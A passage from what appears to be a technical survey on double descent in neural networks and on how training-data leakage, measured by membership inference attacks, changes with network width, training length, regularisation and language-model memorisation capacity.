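A second descent can also occur with clean labels when the task has an exact rule. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 96 and to combine permutations of five objects. In the division task, training error fell to zero after about 5,000 steps, but test accuracy reached its maximum only after about 100,000, a delay known as grokking. The second descent began around the time a hidden layer's information about the inputs stopped growing and started to shrink.

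De Mello Koch and Ghosh conclude that networks first fit their data and then compress it, discarding details that don't help prediction. Their evidence is that compression and the improvement in test error happen at the same time in two algebra tasks. This does not show that compression causes the improvement, or that the same thing happens in image networks with wrong labels, which must keep fitting those labels until training ends.

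### What happens around a wrongly labelled image

Gamba and colleagues examined how networks fit individual training images. They measured how fast the loss on an image changes when the image changes slightly, which is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. They also measured the curvature of the loss. They averaged both measures over copies of each image that were altered only in fine detail, so the copies still looked like natural images.

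In CNNs of widths 1 to 64, trained with 20% label noise and no explicit regularisation, this sensitivity rose and fell with test error. It peaked at width 15, the smallest width at which the networks could fit all their training labels, and the peak was much higher around wrongly labelled images. Only networks wider than this showed double descent over epochs, in both test error and sensitivity. A similar pattern over width appeared on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. It also appeared in ResNet18s trained with data augmentation, with a threshold at width 18, although their test error peaked at a somewhat smaller width.

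The largest networks confidently predicted the wrong label for a whole neighbourhood of altered copies of a mislabelled image. This conflicts with a common picture of benign overfitting, in which a large model predicts the wrong label only very close to each mislabelled example. The largest networks still improved on average because they also fitted the correctly labelled images smoothly, and there were more of those.

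Gamba and colleagues tested this interpretation by giving wrong labels to 80% of the training images in 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Test error still showed double descent on the other 80 classes, but not on the corrupted ones. When they randomised every label in CIFAR-10, sensitivity again peaked and then fell as width increased, while test accuracy stayed near chance. Past the peak, greater width therefore makes the fit smoother regardless of the labels, and a smoother fit helps only where most nearby labels are right.

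### When the peak is weak or missing

Early stopping removes most of these effects. Nakkiran and colleagues did not expect a peak in test error when training stops before a network fits its training labels, because the network never reaches the critical range. When they used the best stopping time for each network, they found no case in which more data raised test error. In one case, ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, test error still peaked as width increased, and they could not explain why.

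Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and varied the weight decay, a regulariser that penalises large weights much like the ridge penalty λ. Weakening it affected test error in a similar way to widening the network, including a peak at an intermediate strength. In other experiments, CNNs trained with a small, fixed weight decay still showed double descent as their width increased. To remove the peak, the penalty therefore has to be strong enough for the network and its data. This agrees with the linear theory, where only a tuned penalty guarantees that the peak disappears.

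*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that these practices may explain why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size. The paper considers double descent useful mainly for what it has taught researchers about generalisation, because practitioners seldom encounter the phenomenon.

Combining networks also reduces the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues combined the predictions of five ResNet18s by vote, which lowered test error most near the threshold. This is expected if the peak comes from variance, because averaging cancels errors that differ between networks. But each network's training data had its own random set of wrong labels, which makes the networks' errors differ more than if all five had trained on one noisy dataset.

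### The compression account

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, turned the effect of averaging into a theory of the peak. They start from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the correct label a probability of q can encode that label in −log q units of information, called nats when the logarithm is natural. Cross-entropy loss is therefore an average code length. They prove that the excess test loss of a single fitted network is at most the sum of four terms:

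- **Approximation and shift:** the change in the fitted model's excess loss when the closest distribution in the model family replaces the true one.
- **Batch regret:** the extra code length that even the best predictor needs, in the worst case, because it does not know which member of the family generated the data.
- **Prior cost:** the additional loss from averaging the models with a prior other than the best one.
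- **Fitted-versus-averaged gap:** the extra loss, again in the worst case, from using one fitted model instead of the Bayesian average, which weights every model by its prior probability and how well it explains the data.

Batch regret can only grow as the model family gets larger, so it cannot produce a second descent. In a histogram model small enough to calculate exactly, the peak appeared in the gap between fitting and averaging.

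To check this in networks, Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 and compared single networks with an approximate Bayesian average. They added random noise to the training steps so that, in the long run, training samples networks in proportion to their posterior probability. They then averaged over ten networks from each of eight runs. With 20% label noise, the loss of single networks peaked near the threshold, but the loss of the average had no pronounced peak.

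They then randomised all the labels. The best prediction was then 10% for every class, which any network in the family gives when its last-layer weights are zero, so the approximation term vanishes. At width 14, single networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats, while the Bayesian average had 2.303, almost exactly the lowest achievable loss of ln 10. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 1 in 5,800 and 1 in 10 for the test label. Much of the height of this peak therefore comes from confidence in wrong answers, which the error rate does not measure.

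Besides averaging networks, the Bayesian method uses a prior that discourages large weights, which regularises each network. Averages of ordinary networks without the prior are therefore a cleaner test of averaging. With 20% label noise, the error rate of an average of 32 or more networks fell steadily as width increased. With random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but did not remove it. These results suggest that averaging alone accounts for a large part of the effect.

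The theorem gives only an upper bound. Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate batch regret or the prior cost for networks, or show that the bound is close to the actual loss. They conclude that the fitted-versus-averaged gap is a major contributor to the peak, but do not claim that it dominates in every setting.

### What the horizontal axis should count

Double descent seems to contradict classical statistics only if having more parameters makes a model more complex. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) reran Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and argued that none of them contradicts the U-shaped curve.

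Decision trees are the clearest case. A single tree can have at most one leaf per training example, so Belkin and colleagues added leaves until the tree reached full size, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. As they added leaves, test error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell steadily, depending on the number of trees. Adding trees never increased it. The peak appeared at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier. Boosting, which adds trees that correct the errors of earlier ones, behaved the same way.

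Curth and colleagues prove that minimum-norm linear regression, which seems to grow in only one way, is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step summarises all the features in n combinations without using the labels, and the second runs ordinary least squares on those combinations. Beyond the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and additional features only improve the summaries. Test error again followed a U-shaped curve when they increased only the number of combinations, and fell steadily when they added only surplus features. Alternating between the two kinds of increase produced several peaks, some of them in models that did not interpolate.

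The argument is stronger for trees, where the experimenter chose to switch, than for minimum-norm regression, where the switch happens automatically at p = n. Anyone who keeps adding features to the regression will therefore see the peak. The decomposition explains that peak but does not show that it is an artefact.

Curth and colleagues also replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. In all these models, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. If sᵢ is the weight of the ith label, then

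effective number of parameters = n × average over inputs of (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A model that averages the 10 nearest of 10,000 training examples gives each of those 10 a weight of 0.1, so its effective number of parameters is 10,000 × 10 × 0.1² = 1,000. On training inputs, an interpolating regression always has an effective number of n, the number of training examples, because each prediction is the example's own label. On new inputs, the effective number falls as the model grows beyond the interpolation threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the points from the second descent lay on a U-shaped curve.

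Allerbo and Schön object that this measure is nearly the same as test error. In linear regression, a sum of labels with weights s₁, …, sₙ and noise variance σ² has variance σ² × (s₁² + … + sₙ²), so the effective number of parameters on new inputs is n/σ² times the variance of the predictions. For independent features, it is 10n at γ = 1.1 and 0.11n at γ = 10, exactly proportional to the variance that creates the peak. The measure still differs from test error because it leaves out bias. When signal and noise have equal strength, models with γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 both have an effective number of n, but their excess errors are 1 and 1.5.

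Their own measure depends on what a model could represent. It is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. The complexity is 0 when all feature vectors are parallel, because the model's prediction for one input then fixes its predictions for all the others, and 1 when they are perpendicular, because the model can then predict each input independently. By this measure, random features and forests do become more complex as they grow, and the second descent remains. The two sides disagree about forests because averaging more trees widens the range of possible predictions but makes each prediction less sensitive to individual labels.

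Curth and colleagues deliberately left neural networks aside. Several measures nonetheless suggest that wider networks learn simpler functions:

- *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) used the curvature of the training loss to estimate how many directions in parameter space the data determine. Among networks with almost no training loss, those with fewer such directions generalised better. Curth and colleagues reply that this measure cannot explain the linear case, because there it does not fall beyond p = n.
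- Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the effective number of parameters to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks do not necessarily make more complex predictions on new images.
- *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible while fitting the training data about equally well.

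Allerbo and Schön reached a similar result in 2026 with one-hidden-layer networks. They used the output's sensitivity to each parameter as the features and averaged the complexity over training, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more. On CIFAR-10, test error showed double descent when plotted against the number of hidden units but not against this complexity measure, because the measured complexity eventually fell as the networks grew. On MNIST, the second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues had switched from reused initial weights to random ones, and Allerbo and Schön concluded that this descent may well be an artefact of the switch.

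That criticism cannot apply to *Deep Double Descent*, which used standard random starts at every width, and Belkin and colleagues' control experiment also counts against it. The averaging is also a problem because, once features change during training, the measure depends on what the network has learned and no longer cleanly separates what a network could represent from what it does represent.

*Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) compares two other measures for neural networks, generalised degrees of freedom and one based on cross-validation. It favours the first, which it found more stable when a model described the data poorly. Generalised degrees of freedom add up how strongly each fitted value responds to its own label. But this sum equals n for every regression network that fits its labels exactly, so it cannot distinguish a network at the peak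 from a much wider one.

The dispute is therefore about whether wider networks are more complex, and the newer measures mostly suggest that they need not be beyond the threshold. None of these measures changes the experimental result in deep networks. When trained on noisy labels without early stopping, a network just wide enough to fit its training data can predict worse than both narrower and wider ones.

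## Experiments on leakage as classifiers grow and train longer

Evidence about leakage from networks that learn their own features comes mainly from experiments, the most direct of which are in *A Blessing of Dimensionality*. Besides proving theorems about linear classifiers, Tan and colleagues trained networks of different widths, saved copies at regular intervals during training and attacked the copies.

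| Task | Network | Training examples per network | Length of training | Reference and target networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100: sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles from 600 yes-or-no facts about what they bought | Two-layer network | 10,000 | 3,000 epochs | 50 and 50 |
| CIFAR-10: classify photographs | ResNet18 | 25,000 | About 256 epochs | 50 and 50 |
| Multi30K: translate English sentences into German | Transformer | 14,500 | 300 epochs | 15 and 15 |

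They drew each training set at random from a larger pool, so an example in the pool could be a member for one network and a non-member for another. They used the loss-threshold attack, with a separate cutoff for each CIFAR-10 and Multi30K example and a single cutoff for all Purchase100 examples. The attacker set each per-example cutoff to best separate the losses of reference networks trained on that example from the losses of those trained without it.

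### Wider networks at their best stopping point

Tan and colleagues first stopped each network at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, as a practitioner might. On all three tasks, wider networks generally had lower test error and higher membership advantage. The trend was similar when they used a single cutoff to attack the CIFAR-10 and Multi30K networks. *Canary in a Coalmine* (2022) also reports that attacks on WideResNets, another family of image networks, succeeded more often as width increased.

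Leakage does not rise with width for every attack. The attack in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* looks for outputs at or above the margin, which is the network's smallest output in favour of the correct class across the training set. In tests on networks of increasing width, the share of training examples close to the margin barely changed, and almost no examples outside the training set reached it. Longer training brought more training examples close to the margin.

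Comparisons between different kinds of network are harder to interpret. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) attacked two CIFAR-10 networks in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, a DenseNet with about 770,000 parameters and a ResNet18 with about 11 million. The membership advantage was 0.22 for the DenseNet and 0.28 for the ResNet18. But the larger network also had lower test accuracy (83% versus 88%), so its higher leakage could come from its design or training as much as from its size.

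### Leakage after test error levels off

Tan and colleagues also attacked the networks throughout training. At every width, membership advantage rose with the number of epochs, and it could keep rising after test error stopped changing.

Test error depends only on whether the top prediction is right, while the attack uses the loss, which also depends on confidence. Suppose that after 50 epochs a network gives the correct label of a photograph a probability of 0.98 if it trained on the photograph and 0.95 if it did not. After 250 epochs, the probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.97. The network classifies the photograph correctly in all four cases, so its error has not changed. But on the log(p/(1 − p)) scale of the likelihood-ratio attack, the difference between member and non-member has grown from about 1 to almost 6.

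Someone monitoring only the validation error would therefore not notice that additional epochs were exposing the training data. Cross-entropy loss on held-out data is a better guide, because comparing it with the training loss shows how far the two have separated. But it is still an average, so it reveals little about individual examples.

### Comparing widths at equal leakage

In a third comparison, Tan and colleagues stopped training each network when its membership advantage reached a chosen value. Wider networks reached that value in fewer epochs and had lower test error at that point. When the researchers instead stopped every network at the same test error, the wider ones leaked less.

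This result and the finding that wider networks leak more can both be true, because the two comparisons stop training at different points. An example with invented figures for two networks illustrates this.

| Network | Epochs | Test error | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, at its best validation error | 100 | 14% | 0.20 |
| Wide | 20 | 14% | 0.12 |
| Wide | 30 | 12% | 0.20 |
| Wide, at its best validation error | 80 | 10% | 0.30 |

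If both networks train to their best validation error, the wide one leaks more, because it continues past 14% error to reach 10% and leakage rises along the way. If the wide network stops after 20 epochs, it matches the narrow network's accuracy and leaks less. Extra width therefore gives the developer better options, but the usual stopping rule selects the most accurate one, which also leaks more.

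Tan and colleagues interpret this to mean that wide networks learn the general pattern even faster than they memorise individual examples. This interpretation describes the curves, but the researchers leave the mechanism as an open question. The advantage of width appears only once test error is fairly low, so a wide network may not have the better trade-off very early in training.

Wider networks also had better trade-offs between test error and leakage when Tan and colleagues trained ResNet18s with private gradient descent, as they had with early stopping. They tried 19 noise levels, with ε from 1 to 100, and six learning rates. For each width, they kept the settings that no other setting beat on both test error and leakage.

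The main weakness of these comparisons is the attack they use. Equal average leakage does not mean that the most exposed people face equal risk. Tan and colleagues therefore measured how many members an attacker could find at a false positive rate of 1%, and wider networks still did better. But their test applied a single cutoff to all examples, which is a poor way to identify members with confidence. When Carlini and colleagues built up their likelihood-ratio attack step by step, a version with a separate standard for each example found 1.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Rescaling the losses and fitting bell curves to them multiplied that figure by 3.3. The widths might rank differently under this stronger attack.

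The training sets were also small, with 10,000 to 25,000 examples. In linear regression with a fixed number of parameters, an individual's exposure is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so the amounts of leakage measured here may not carry over to much larger datasets. A developer who wants to stop training at a chosen level of leakage must also first train reference networks to measure it. Tan and colleagues warn that this kind of tuning can create false confidence, and they do not recommend early stopping as the only defence.

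### A few exposed images in an accurate network

*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) showed that an average can hide almost all of the risk. The networks it studied were trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and their training and test accuracy differed by about one percentage point.

The attacker selected only images that were likely to be vulnerable. It compared reference networks' outputs for each candidate image with their outputs for other images, and selected candidates for which hardly any other images had similar outputs. For each selected image, the attacker recorded the losses of reference networks that had not trained on it. If the target network's loss was lower than about 99% of these, the attacker answered "member".

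| | 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Test accuracy | 96% | 98% |
| Images selected as targets | 28 | 16 |
| Members found (recall) | 6.1% | 73.9% |
| "Member" verdicts that were correct (precision) | 72% | 93% |

Ten times as much training raised test accuracy by two percentage points and left the accuracy gap unchanged, but the share of members found rose twelvefold. Long and colleagues selected the target images again for each length of training, so the two columns cover different sets of images, and part of the increase may come from the selection.

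A looser cutoff does not explain the attack's greater success on the longer-trained networks. Precision and recall together imply false positive rates of about 2.4% after 1,000 epochs and 5.3% after 10,000. But with a stricter cutoff, the attack on the longer-trained networks still found 45.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1.6%.

The 16 images came from a pool of 20,000. Identifying them perfectly would add less than 0.001 to the membership advantage averaged over the pool, so an average-case attack such as the one Tan and colleagues used could miss them. Long and colleagues found much weaker leakage in two tables of personal data. Among 13 selected people in a census dataset, their attack found 5.2% of members with 74% precision. For five selected patients in a cancer dataset, it found 3.2% with 89% precision.

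Training on one record can also change a network's predictions for others. For one person in the census data, the direct attack found nothing at its usual cutoff. Long and colleagues then searched for 15 other inputs on which reference networks' predictions changed when that person's record was in the training data. Combining the predictions on these inputs identified the record in 14% of the networks trained on it, with no false positives. A defence that hides only a network's loss on its own training examples would not stop this attack.

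### When individual examples become exposed

Leakage could rise with training because all examples gradually become a little easier to identify, or because some become much easier. To distinguish the two, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, followed individual training images over 400 epochs. Every ten epochs they ran the likelihood-ratio attack and calculated its true and false positive rates separately for each image.

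On CIFAR-10, some images remained almost impossible to identify, while others moved abruptly from low to high risk. At the point in a WideResNet's training when images changed risk groups most, about 14% of the low-risk group moved to the high-risk group between consecutive measurements. The average image's risk changed far less on MNIST.

Network size also mattered. In a three-layer network with 64 filters, the average image's true and false positive rates moved about three times as far over training as in one with 32 filters. The deeper WideResNet added only another 5%. Three networks are too few to tell whether leakage levels off with size or whether depth matters less than width here.

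Over 70% of the images that were vulnerable at the end of training had already shown that vulnerability by epoch 150. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is an early window in which a developer could intervene. That figure leaves out false alarms, the images flagged early that turn out to be safe. The measurements are also noisy, because each relies on 20 reference networks. Only about half of these are trained on any given image, so an image's measured rates can change only in steps of about 0.1. Chen and colleagues flag images by adding up the changes in their risk, and random fluctuations also increase that total.

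### Which examples leak most

The images hardest for the networks to learn became the most exposed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an image's final risk correlated strongly with the networks' uncertainty about it and moderately with how long they took to learn it. The risk had almost no correlation with the size of the image's gradient, which measures how strongly the image influences the parameters at one moment in training.

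Mislabelled examples are an extreme case. An attacker can answer "member" whenever a network's predicted label for an example matches the example's training label. By definition, this attacker's advantage on any one example is exactly Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual memorisation score. If a cat mislabelled "lorry" has a score of 0.98, the attacker therefore has an advantage of 0.98 on that image, using only the network's predicted label. The attack has an advantage of at least 0.3 on each of the 32% of ImageNet images that scored 0.3 or more.

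Correctly labelled examples can also be exposed if they are unusual. Dorseuil and colleagues extended their result for linear regression, in which exposure depends on both an unusual input and a badly predicted label, to the last layer of a trained network. For a classifier with two classes, their score is

(1 − q)/q × h/(1 − h)

where q is the probability that the network gives the correct label and h is the leverage, which measures how strongly the example's label affects its own prediction. A typical example with q = 0.9 and h = 0.05 scores 0.006, while an odd one with q = h = 0.5 scores 1.

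To test the score, they ranked training examples by it and compared the ranking with the results of a likelihood-ratio attack that used 200 reference networks. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the top 5% of the ranking contained 63% of the 1% of images most vulnerable to the attack. The top 5% ranked by training loss contained 54%, and a random ranking would be expected to contain 5%. For a CIFAR-100 network, the score found 37% and training loss found 24%. The score needs only one trained network, so calculating it is at least a thousand times faster than training the reference networks.

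The approximation is least accurate for networks that interpolate. As h approaches 1, the score is only a small fraction of the true change in loss (about a tenth at h = 0.95 in linear regression). It may still rank the examples correctly, but it would greatly understate how exposed they are.

Khalil and colleagues examined the images that a loss-threshold attack identified in a well-regularised CIFAR-10 network at a false positive rate of 1%. In plots of the network's internal features, most of these images lay near the edge of their class. They included a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird against a large sky. For such images, the network often relied on incidental details, such as the net. This evidence is visual and comes from one network, and the attack used a single cutoff, so it does not show how each image's loss would have changed if the network had not been trained on it.

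Dorseuil and colleagues point to earlier work by Carlini and others on a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed examples and retraining often exposes another layer of vulnerable examples. An example is unusual only relative to the rest of the training set, so a previously safe example can stand out once its closest neighbours are removed.

### Regularisation, pruning and sparsity as defences

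Khalil and colleagues compared several ways of training the same networks. The weight penalty in their table is the same kind used in ridge regression. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and label smoothing trains the network to give the training label a probability slightly below 1.

| Training method | Purchase100: test accuracy | Purchase100: advantage | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: advantage |
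|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 0.14 | 87.9% | 0.22 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.10 | 87.9% | 0.22 |
| Weak weight penalty | 89.3% | 0.07 | 91.5% | 0.19 |
| Weight penalty ten times stronger | 76.2% | 0.02 | 59.7% | 0.01 |
| Weak penalty and 25% dropout | 87.1% | 0.04 | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| Weak penalty and 50% dropout | 84.5% | 0.02 | 84.9% | 0.08 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 0.16 | 86.5% | 0.37 |
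| Differential privacy | 61.2% | 0.01 | 59.6% | 0.01 |

Early stopping made almost no difference to leakage on CIFAR-10. The network had fitted 99.97% of its training labels by the time training stopped, so most of the leakage had already occurred. This agrees with the results of Tan and colleagues, who obtained their better trade-offs by choosing the stopping point according to leakage instead of accuracy.

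A weak weight penalty improved both accuracy and privacy, and adding a little dropout reduced leakage further. Up to a point, regularisation reduces leakage without lowering accuracy, because an unregularised network fits details that help neither accuracy nor privacy. Beyond that point, further gains in privacy reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty did about as well as differential privacy on both measures, but it does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

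Label smoothing increased leakage on both datasets, even though it slightly improved test accuracy on Purchase100. Khalil and colleagues suggest that it leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs for training examples. If a network has learned to give its training labels a particular probability, an attacker can identify training examples by how close their label's probability is to that value.

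Long and colleagues' results also suggest that regularisation protects most examples better than it protects the most exposed ones. A weak weight penalty raised test accuracy from 98% to 99% and cut the number of vulnerable MNIST images, selected by a looser rule than before, from 52 to one. But their attack found the remaining image in about 55% of the networks trained on it. With a penalty ten times stronger, one image remained vulnerable. The paper gives two figures, 4% and 34%, for how often the attack found it.

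The choice of optimiser can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At the most active point of training, 2.7% of low-risk images became high-risk within one measurement interval under stochastic gradient descent, compared with 0.9% under sharpness-aware minimisation.

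Pruning removes some of a network's connections, usually after training. If extra parameters store individual examples, pruning should reduce leakage, but Tan and colleagues cite one study that found it an effective defence and another that found it could create a vulnerability. Developers usually train a pruned network further on the same data, and the network can memorise examples during that training too.

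A more selective approach is to shrink only the parameters that contribute most to leakage. In *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning*, Zhang, Hu and Wei (2024) measured how strongly each parameter of a ResNet18 affects the difference between the network's average loss on members and non-members. The top 20% of parameters accounted for 89% of the total effect. The researchers then trained the network further while penalising the absolute size of each parameter, with heavier penalties for those with the largest effect, which pushes many of them to zero.

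Zhang and colleagues measured attacks by the probability that the attack rates a random training example as more likely to be a member of the training set than a random example from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images, their method reduced this probability from 0.72 to 0.54 for a loss-based attack, while test accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.4%. The method improved accuracy in two other kinds of network.

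Much of the leakage remained in harder tests. Among the 500 training images most vulnerable before the defence, an attacker could still find 34% at a false positive rate of 5%. An attacker who had access to the parameters and used the average value of the loss gradient scored 0.80 after the defence, down from 0.98. The method directly reduces the average difference in loss, so it should weaken loss-based attacks most. The result also does not show that the other 80% of parameters are harmless, because the researchers measured the effect of small changes to each parameter around one trained network.

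### Leakage at the test-error peak

None of these experiments measures leakage in a network through the test-error peak. No published study appears to do so with noisy labels, either across widths or across epochs. Tan and colleagues stopped training each network in their width comparison at its lowest validation error, which removes most of the peak. Their comparison over epochs used CIFAR-10 with clean labels, where Nakkiran and colleagues had found no peak during training.

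The closest experiment is one version of Tan and colleagues' tests on support vector machines. It used 100 artificial examples with 20% label noise and between 5 and 900 features. This range crosses the interpolation threshold, but the regularisation changes there, which invalidates the comparison where the peak should be. Tan and colleagues also always gave the attacked example its correct label, so the experiment does not show what happens to mislabelled examples.

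The memorisation score allows a partial prediction for networks. Suppose that 20% of the training labels in a ten-class task are wrong, and that networks at the peak and beyond it fit all of them. Measured against the true labels, test error is 45% at the peak and 20% in a much wider network, with mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. For the attacker who checks only whether the network predicts the given label, the advantages are:

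| Training examples | At the peak | Much wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Mislabelled | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Average leakage falls during the second descent, as Yeom and colleagues proved it must for this attack. Leakage rises slightly for mislabelled examples, because a more accurate network is less likely to give an image that wrong label unless it was trained on the mislabelled example. The calculation does not cover attackers who also use the network's confidence. In the linear theory, such attackers can become more successful as test error falls.

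To find out, researchers would need to train networks at closely spaced widths around the threshold, without early stopping, and run the likelihood-ratio attack at each width. They would need to report results for clean and mislabelled examples separately, at a low false positive rate. Non-members would need wrong labels at the same rate as members, because otherwise a wrong label alone would be evidence of membership.

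The peak over epochs appears only above a critical noise level. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, conclude from a solvable model that early stopping remains effective above a second, higher level. An experiment with one noise level could therefore miss the peak or show only one kind of behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained 100 networks per width for CIFAR-10. With the same number per width, testing 12 widths at three noise levels would require 3,600 training runs. Checkpoints saved during these runs would also show how leakage changes over epochs.

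## Experiments that measure how much a network can store

Researchers can also approach the interpolation threshold by keeping the network fixed and changing the amount of training data. Nakkiran and colleagues located the threshold by counting how many examples a training procedure can fit, but that number depends on how hard the examples are. By measuring storage in bits, researchers can compare image labels, random strings and sentences on one scale, and calculate what share of a network's capacity its training data take up.

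### Separating memorisation from generalisation by compression

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by how much a model helps to compress its training data. As in Cheng and Spiegel's account, text that a model predicts well has a short code, measured here in bits. A short code alone does not prove memorisation, because the model may predict a sentence well simply by knowing English. They therefore bring in a reference model that stands for the general pattern:

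unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

In practice, "with both models" means using whichever of the two gives the shorter code. Suppose a 64-token passage takes 1,000 bits if every token is equally likely, 250 bits with the reference model and 200 bits with the trained model. The trained model saves 800 bits. Of these, 50 are unintended memorisation, and the other 750 count as generalisation.

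This estimates the quantity that Feldman and colleagues bounded in theory. It resembles counterfactual memorisation, but uses a reference model in place of networks trained without the example. The estimate is too high if the reference model is weak, because it then counts ordinary knowledge of the language as memorisation, and too low if the reference model has itself memorised the passage.

### Capacity from random strings

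If each token in a string is drawn uniformly at random, no model can predict an unseen string better than chance, so any bits a model saves in encoding its training strings come from memorisation.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on sets of random 64-token strings, for a million steps of 2,048 strings each. When the sets were small, the networks stored nearly all the information in them. As the sets grew, the total stored information levelled off at the network's capacity. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits for networks with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for those with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

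A network with a million parameters and a capacity of 3.6 million bits can store about 5,100 strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the training set has 50,000 strings, the network still stores 3.6 million bits in total, an average of 72 bits per string. Once a network is full, average memorisation per example falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

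Enlarging the dataset until training fails, which Allerbo and Schön consider often impossible for overparameterised models, is affordable here because the networks are small.

### The test-loss peak when the data fill the network

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text. On small datasets, the networks memorised more as the data grew. Test loss peaked around the point where the information in the data reached the capacity measured on random strings. With still more data, both test loss and unintended memorisation fell.

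This second descent differs from the one seen in image classifiers as they get wider. Widening a network beyond the threshold keeps it in the interpolation regime, where training error is zero, whereas adding data takes it out of that regime because it can no longer fit every example exactly. Its training loss then rises and its test loss falls, narrowing the gap between them.

Adding parameters and adding data therefore also affect leakage differently. In the linear models described earlier, adding parameters beyond the threshold can make the best attack stronger even as test error falls. Once the network is past the test-error peak, adding data to a model of fixed size improves both accuracy and average privacy. It lowers γ, which reduces both the variance behind the peak and the average leverage that exposes training examples.

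With enough training text, Morris and colleagues could, on average, extract training passages no more often than passages the model had never seen, so the extractions succeeded because the text was predictable. But a network trained past its capacity still memorised unusual passages, especially those with the rarest words, and it could reproduce one sequence of Japanese words from a single token.

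Morris and colleagues originally called the change at capacity "grokking", a word that usually refers to a delay during training. They presented a retitled version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, at the ICML conference in 2026. It keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits but no longer uses "grokking" in its summary.

### A law for membership inference

The same study fitted a formula for how well a loss-based attack identifies training passages. It measures success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "member" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of members found). With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attacker who guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.5. The law is

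F1 = ½ × [1 + c₁ × s(c₂ × (x + c₃))]

where s is the logistic function used earlier, c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. The paper, including its revision of June 2025, prints x as capacity divided by the size of the dataset. That must be a slip. Because c₂ is negative, the printed form would make membership inference easier as the dataset grows, which is the opposite of what the experiments found. The constants reproduce the paper's predictions if x is instead the size of the data per parameter:

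x = number of tokens × log₂(vocabulary size) / number of parameters

The network in the largest test had 1,556,075,200 parameters and trained on 170,654,583 sequences of 64 tokens. With GPT-2's standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each token takes up to 15.62 bits, so the data amount to about 1.706 × 10¹¹ bits, or x = 109.6 bits per parameter. In the formula, c₂ × (x + c₃) is then −0.034 × 76.5 = −2.60, the logistic function gives 0.069, and F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × 0.069) = 0.546. The paper's predicted F1 was 0.55, and the observed F1 was 0.546.

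Morris and colleagues fitted the law on smaller networks and checked it on two larger ones, choosing dataset sizes for which the law predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Data per parameter (bits) | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 109.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 49.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 12.1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
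| 125 million | 13.6 million | 109.6 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 125 million | 6.1 million | 49.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 125 million | 1.5 million | 12.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The predictions are good at both ends of the curve and worst in the middle, where it is steep. They are a suitable test of the law because it depends only on the ratio of data to parameters, and the larger network has more than ten times as many parameters as the smaller one.

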